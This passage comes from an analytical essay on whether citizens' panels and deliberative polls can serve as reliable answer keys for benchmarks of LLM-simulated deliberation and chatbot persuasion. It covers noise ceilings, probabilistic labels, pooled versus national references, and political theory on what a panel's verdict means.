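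Jang and colleagues also checked whether the models were reproducing a memorized answer. When asked directly, all six correctly gave the real panel's recommendation, which was to resume construction, but this did not lead their simulated citizens to the same result. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

### Other scores against human deliberation

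Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, scored five models against the 2019 poll that supplied DeliberationBench's tax and benefit proposals. They gave the models profiles of 526 participants and the briefing material, then compared the changes in the models' answers with the changes in the real participants' answers. The clearest differences were on five questions about the opposing party. Hostility fell by 0.21 points among the real participants but rose by 0.50 points among those simulated by GPT-5.1. It fell five to seven times too much with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3.

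GPT-5.1's reversal is far too large to be explained by noise. The estimate that the three models shifted five to seven times as much as the humans is much less certain, because it divides by a small human shift with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.33. Across that interval, the ratio ranges from about three to 15. The interval comes from only one panel, so it doesn't account for differences between panels.

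Wali and Tayyab also report that GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from the participants on 12 of 47 policy questions, or 26%. The American and Spanish panels of 2023 disagreed about as often, moving in opposite directions on 10 of the 36 chatbot proposals in DeliberationBench, or 28%. Those panels came from different countries and discussed a different subject, so the comparison is rough. Without a second panel on the 2019 questions, nobody can say how many of the 12 reversals are due to the model rather than to variation between panels.

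The most useful check replaced the political briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess. After this change, the participants simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the human shift. This result and the control groups in Meta's forum both show why a before-and-after change is not enough to establish that the arguments had any effect.

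Researchers can also score the structure of a group's opinions instead of its verdict. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which is high when members agree on policies to the same extent that they agree on the underlying concerns. In 1,980 simulated discussions on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies, this consistency improved only slightly. *Can LLMs deliberate?* reports that the range of perspectives in the simulated groups was about a third of that in human groups (6.5 against 18.8). The index doesn't depend on which side an assembly took, so a narrow or accidental majority distorts the comparison less. It still needs human groups as a reference, and different members of those groups might have produced a different score.

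### Better answer keys

The most direct remedy is to run a second panel on at least some of the benchmark's proposals. A deliberative poll with hundreds of participants could approximate this by randomly splitting them into two panels, each with its own experts and question sessions. Each panel's result would be noisier, but comparing the two would show how much the result depends on the event, and their average would include two events instead of one.

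Researchers who can't afford a second panel can at least publish a *noise ceiling*, the best score a perfect model could be expected to get. Tests of AI judges often include something similar. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the reliability of both a single human rater and the average of several. *C-World* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rank attempts at computer tasks, reports an average correlation of 0.773 between human raters and treats this as the ceiling for models.

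A model can score higher against a human or a panel than a second human or panel would. Two panels' verdicts are both noisy, so they correlate at the reliability, R, while a perfect model adds no noise of its own and would correlate with one panel at √R. With a reliability of 0.6, a second panel would correlate with the first at 0.6 and a perfect model at 0.77. A model can therefore predict the first panel better than a second panel does and still have plenty of room to improve.

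Researchers also need to include the right kind of noise in the ceiling. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) tests its human reference by removing one participant at a time and finds that the results barely change, with correlations of 0.95 or more. The reference therefore doesn't depend on any one person, but, as the paper notes, it still depends on the sample. For a deliberative poll, removing one discussion group at a time would be more informative, though it would still miss anything that affected the whole event.

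For majority verdicts, benchmark designers can use *probabilistic labels*. If 50.7% of a panel of 393 supported a proposal, they could assign a probability of about 0.59 that most of the public would support it after deliberation, instead of labeling it "yes". A model that answered "yes" would earn 0.59 of a point, and one that answered "no" would earn 0.41. At 67% support, "yes" would earn almost the whole point. The same approach works for the direction of a shift in opinion. For the American result on AI-assisted relationships, the probability that deliberation moved people away from disclosure would be only about 0.65 after subtracting the control group's change.

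A cruder solution is to drop near-ties. For the chatbot proposals, that would leave the 15 significant American shifts. But selecting by size favours proposals where chance exaggerated the shift, so models would seem to influence people too little. Choosing the proposals with one panel and scoring the models with another would be safer.

Dropping near-ties also removes the proposals on which deliberation left opinion unchanged. Chang and colleagues point out that these are considered judgments too, since participants kept their views after hearing the counterarguments. A chatbot that moved its users by two points on such a proposal would be changing opinion where deliberation had not, and a benchmark that kept only large shifts would not detect this.

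## When is disagreement between panels error, and when is it a real difference?

A benchmark designer with two conflicting verdicts can average them or keep them separate. Averaging makes sense if the panels were two attempts to measure the same thing, but otherwise it loses information. Statistics can show that a gap is too large to be due to chance, but whether the gap is an error depends on what a verdict is supposed to be, and political theorists disagree about that.

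In two earlier cases, panels gave different answers to the same question. In Greater Manchester, 10 of 17 jurors on one jury favoured letting council planners use patient records, compared with 6 of 17 on a matched jury. In Meta's 2023 forum, the Spanish panel ended mildly in favour of human-like chatbots, with an average score of 5.57, while the German panel ended mildly against them, with 4.77.

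### A verdict as an estimate

Fishkin treats a verdict as an estimate of what a particular public would think after deliberating. Fishkin and Luskin note that random samples match the population only on average. On this view, the two Manchester juries were noisy estimates of the same quantity, and their disagreement was error. The remedy is to combine their votes, which gives 16 out of 34, or 47%. The margin of error would be about 17 points even if the jurors had been a random sample, so nobody knows which side the public would take.

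The disagreement between the Spanish and German panels may reflect a real difference. Luskin and colleagues describe deliberation as helping people see which policies they should favour "in light of their own values and interests", and Spaniards and Germans may differ in both. The disagreement would count as error only if it would have disappeared had Spain or Germany held a second panel.

### A verdict as a decision

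Proceduralists hold that a decision gets its authority from how people made it. In the simplest version, a fair procedure is enough. The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, objects that nothing is fairer than flipping a coin. Adding discussion doesn't answer the objection, because people could deliberate and then choose at random among the options that still had some support. Almost nobody would accept laws made this way, so Estlund concludes that we expect good reasons to affect the result of a vote. A proceduralist can answer that a vote, unlike a coin, tends to select what most people think best, and that this matters even if no answer is correct.

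Correctness still matters in Estlund's own theory. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund compares democracy to a criminal trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner innocent must not open the cell, and a neighbour who thinks an acquitted defendant guilty must not take revenge. Both duties hold even when the jury was wrong, but only because trials tend to get things right. No one would have a duty to respect the verdicts of a court that convicted people at random.

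So if the National Health Service had promised to follow the first Manchester jury, it could have had good reason to give planners the records even though the second jury would have refused. A single disagreement doesn't invalidate a decision, but frequent disagreement would be more serious, since juries that contradicted each other half the time on yes-or-no questions would look no better than coin flips. Disagreement also harms the people affected. In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, Hedden argues that the rule of law requires similar treatment of similar cases, and counts unpredictable verdicts as a reason for court juries not to deliberate.

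Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, goes further than Estlund and uses no standard of good outcomes independent of the procedure. On this view, a decision is legitimate if the process was politically fair and treated people fairly as sources of knowledge. Two matched juries could both meet these conditions and reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. The same is true of two national panels, each of which would in any case represent only its own public.

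None of this gives much support to using a panel's verdict as an answer key for AI models. Estlund says a democratic decision gives people moral reasons to comply with it, but no especially strong reason to *believe* it is correct. A company's panel doesn't make law, so it is also unclear who would have to comply with its verdict.

### A verdict as evidence of the right answer

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, makes the more ambitious claim that inclusive deliberation tends to find better answers. *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (Estlund and Landemore, 2018) illustrates this with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which different jurors contribute things the others lack. One produces a knife just like the supposedly unusual murder weapon, and another, who grew up in a violent slum, knows how people hold such a knife. Landemore argues that larger and more inclusive groups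 contain more ways of thinking about a problem, and that a random sample is the next best thing when not everyone can take part.

If that is right and the question has a better answer, at least one of the Manchester juries was wrong. Agreement between them would have been evidence that they were right, much as it is when two laboratories get the same result.

The mathematical support comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one of two options is correct, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and voters are right or wrong independently. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 99 is right 98% of the time.

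Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is less reliable when each voter is barely better than chance. Estlund describes a majority of 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time as almost certain to be correct, but the probability is about 73%. He rejects the theorem as a basis for democracy, partly because people can easily be right less than half the time. In a racist society, for example, a shared prejudice could make most voters wrong about race.

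Independence is hard to get because people's judgments can be correlated even if they never meet, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?*. If sunshine makes jurors lenient, one juror's vote to acquit is a clue to the weather and therefore to how the others will vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes, including shared evidence and shared concepts. Researchers can restore independence by considering only cases in which these causes are the same, but some of those cases will involve misleading evidence. Most people are probably wrong in such cases, and enlarging the group makes a wrong majority more likely.

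### Different publics, different answers

If human-like chatbots are simply good or bad, then either the Spanish or the German panel made a mistake. Pluralists reply that the right policy for a society can depend on what its members value, so both panels may have been right.

Landemore's theory allows for real differences between panels. The abstract of one of her papers, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Democratic Reason*, describes groups as picking the better answer "within a given context and a set of values". Estlund and Landemore also allow that "correct" may mean something culturally dependent and temporary. They note that diversity in how people approach a problem helps a group solve it, whereas differences in fundamental values make that harder. Merging the Spanish and German panels might therefore improve their answer about how chatbots affect people, but not their answer about how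 much privacy is worth.

Pluralism can be used to excuse any disagreement between countries' panels, because a chance difference can be mistaken for a difference in national character. A pluralist should be able to show that a second panel in each country would repeat the difference, and that the difference comes from values rather than beliefs about facts.

Some of the disagreement about human-like chatbots seems to be factual. Chang and colleagues report that by the end, a majority of the Spanish panel thought people would feel less lonely with chatbots, but only 38.9% of the German panel did. Chatbots may affect loneliness differently in the two countries. If they don't, one panel was mistaken about something that bears directly on whether to make chatbots human-like, and better evidence might have brought the verdicts closer together.

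Pluralism also needs limits. Estlund doesn't let every point of view count against a political arrangement. He excludes, for example, the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others. Without a limit like this, a panel that voted to strip a minority of its rights would count as correct for its society.

### Why agreement does not prove validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high are reliable but not valid.

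The British juries on health data show that agreement alone can't establish accuracy. Their majorities matched on 12 of 15 uses. If every use has a right answer, one jury was right and the other wrong on each of the three mismatches. On the 12 matches, both could have been right every time or wrong every time. The mismatches therefore cap the juries' overall accuracy at 90%, but it could be as low as 10% despite the 12 matches.

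Agreement is more informative when panels have little in common. As an illustration, suppose that a briefing booklet is sound 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. A panel chooses the better of two options 90% of the time with a sound booklet, and 10% of the time with a misleading one. The table gives the probability that a unanimous set of panels is right:

| Panels that all agree | Each has a different author's booklet | All have the same booklet |
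|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

With a shared booklet, extra panels cannot raise the figure above 80%, the chance that the booklet is sound. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, reach an equivalent result for individual jurors. Hedden describes Richard Dawkins's proposal to convict defendants only if two separate juries find them guilty. The limit applies here too, because a second jury would protect defendants from an unusual first one but not from a lying witness whom both juries believed.

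The four national panels of 2023 shared a sponsor, a recruitment firm, software and an advisory committee, which vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. If the materials overlooked a good argument against human-like chatbots, all four panels probably missed it.

The panels also all relied on volunteers. YouGov interviewed 16,344 people who had already chosen to join its survey panels, and about a third said they were interested in the forum. Of those who were then invited, 38.9% took part. At these rates, only about 13% of the people interviewed would have taken part even if everyone interested had been invited.

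Suppose that, after deliberating, 56% of such willing people would support a proposal but only 46% of everyone else would. Overall support would be about 47%, yet large panels would consistently report a majority in favour. Weighting by age, gender and education would not correct this if willing and unwilling people who matched on all three differed in their opinions.

### What the control groups can rule out

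In each country, the organisers kept some of the people who had expressed interest as a control group that did not deliberate. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' shifts in opinion on 36 proposals in each of four countries. The shifts differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons, when chance would produce about seven. The event therefore changed opinions on some proposals.

This comparison requires the two groups to be alike, but the German groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, despite being similar in age, sex and education. Uneven participation is one likely reason, because 81% of the German controls completed a second questionnaire but only 40% of invited Germans attended the weekend event. Chang and colleagues also don't describe the assignment to the two groups as random.

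Differences between participants and controls can make countries appear to disagree. In both Brazil and Germany, panel support fell for a proposal to let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without the other person knowing. Yet after subtracting the controls' shifts, the effect of deliberation was −0.73 in Brazil and +0.45 in Germany, both statistically significant. The German figure is positive only because support among the German controls started 0.72 points higher than among the participants and fell by more.

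The control groups also provide a second sample of each public. Before deliberation, the German panel rated the use of people's online activity 1.14 points lower than the American panel did, but the gap between the two control groups was only 0.56 points. About half of the apparent national difference may therefore come from who took part. The gap between Germany and Brazil shrinks proportionally less, from 2.97 points between the panels to 2.11 between the controls.

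A comparison with these controls can't show what the two-thirds of interviewees who weren't interested would have concluded, or whether a different booklet would have moved the panels the other way.

### One pooled reference or one for each public?

The four panels' final ratings on the use of online activity average 5.40, or mild support, but Brazil's rating was 6.73 and Germany's was 3.92. If the average were used as the reference, a chatbot that brought its German users to 5.40 would match it while persuading them to accept something their own panel had rejected.

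On the other hand, a pooled reference contains less noise. Let τ² be the variance of true considered opinion between publics, σ² the error variance of a single panel, and K the number of panels. If researchers use a country's own panel as the reference, the expected squared error is σ². If they use the average of all K panels, it is

τ²(1 − 1/K) + σ²/K

The average across panels estimates a public's view more accurately than that public's own panel does when the variance between publics (τ²) is smaller than the variance of a panel's error in estimating its own public's view (σ²). This is true however many panels are averaged.

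The 2023 results allow a rough estimate. Suppose each panel has a standard error of 0.21 points, which includes an allowance for the event. The observed gaps between countries then imply that true opinion varies with a standard deviation of about 0.42 points for levels and 0.20 for shifts. The typical error of each possible reference, in points, would be:

| Reference for one country | Level | Shift |
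|---|---|---|
| Its own panel | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average of all four panels | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| One other country's panel | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Each country clearly needs its own reference for levels. For shifts, the average does about as well as a country's own panel, although the country's own panel would do better if the event added no error (0.15 against 0.23). Using another country's panel is the worst choice in both columns, and anyone who used DeliberationBench to score a chatbot for Spanish users would be doing that.

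Statisticians often compromise by moving each country's result part of the way towards the average. Under the same assumptions, the best weights for levels are about 80% on the country's own panel and 20% on the average, which would raise the German rating from 3.92 to about 4.2. This adjustment doesn't correct for bias in who took part, including the problem with German attendance.

Each option also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Separate references require a panel in every country, and countries without one would probably get an American or a pooled standard by default. A pooled reference needs weights, and choosing them is a political decision. Equal weights give Spain as much influence as Brazil, while weighting by population gives Brazil more than four times Spain's influence.

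A designer can pool the panels for some proposals and keep a separate reference for each public on others. When the question is mainly factual, such as whether chatbots reduce loneliness, pooling brings in more evidence and more ways of thinking about it. When the question is mainly about what people want, there is a stronger case for giving each public its own reference. On some proposals the choice hardly matters. For example, all four panels opposed letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, so a pooled reference would take the same side as each country's own panel.
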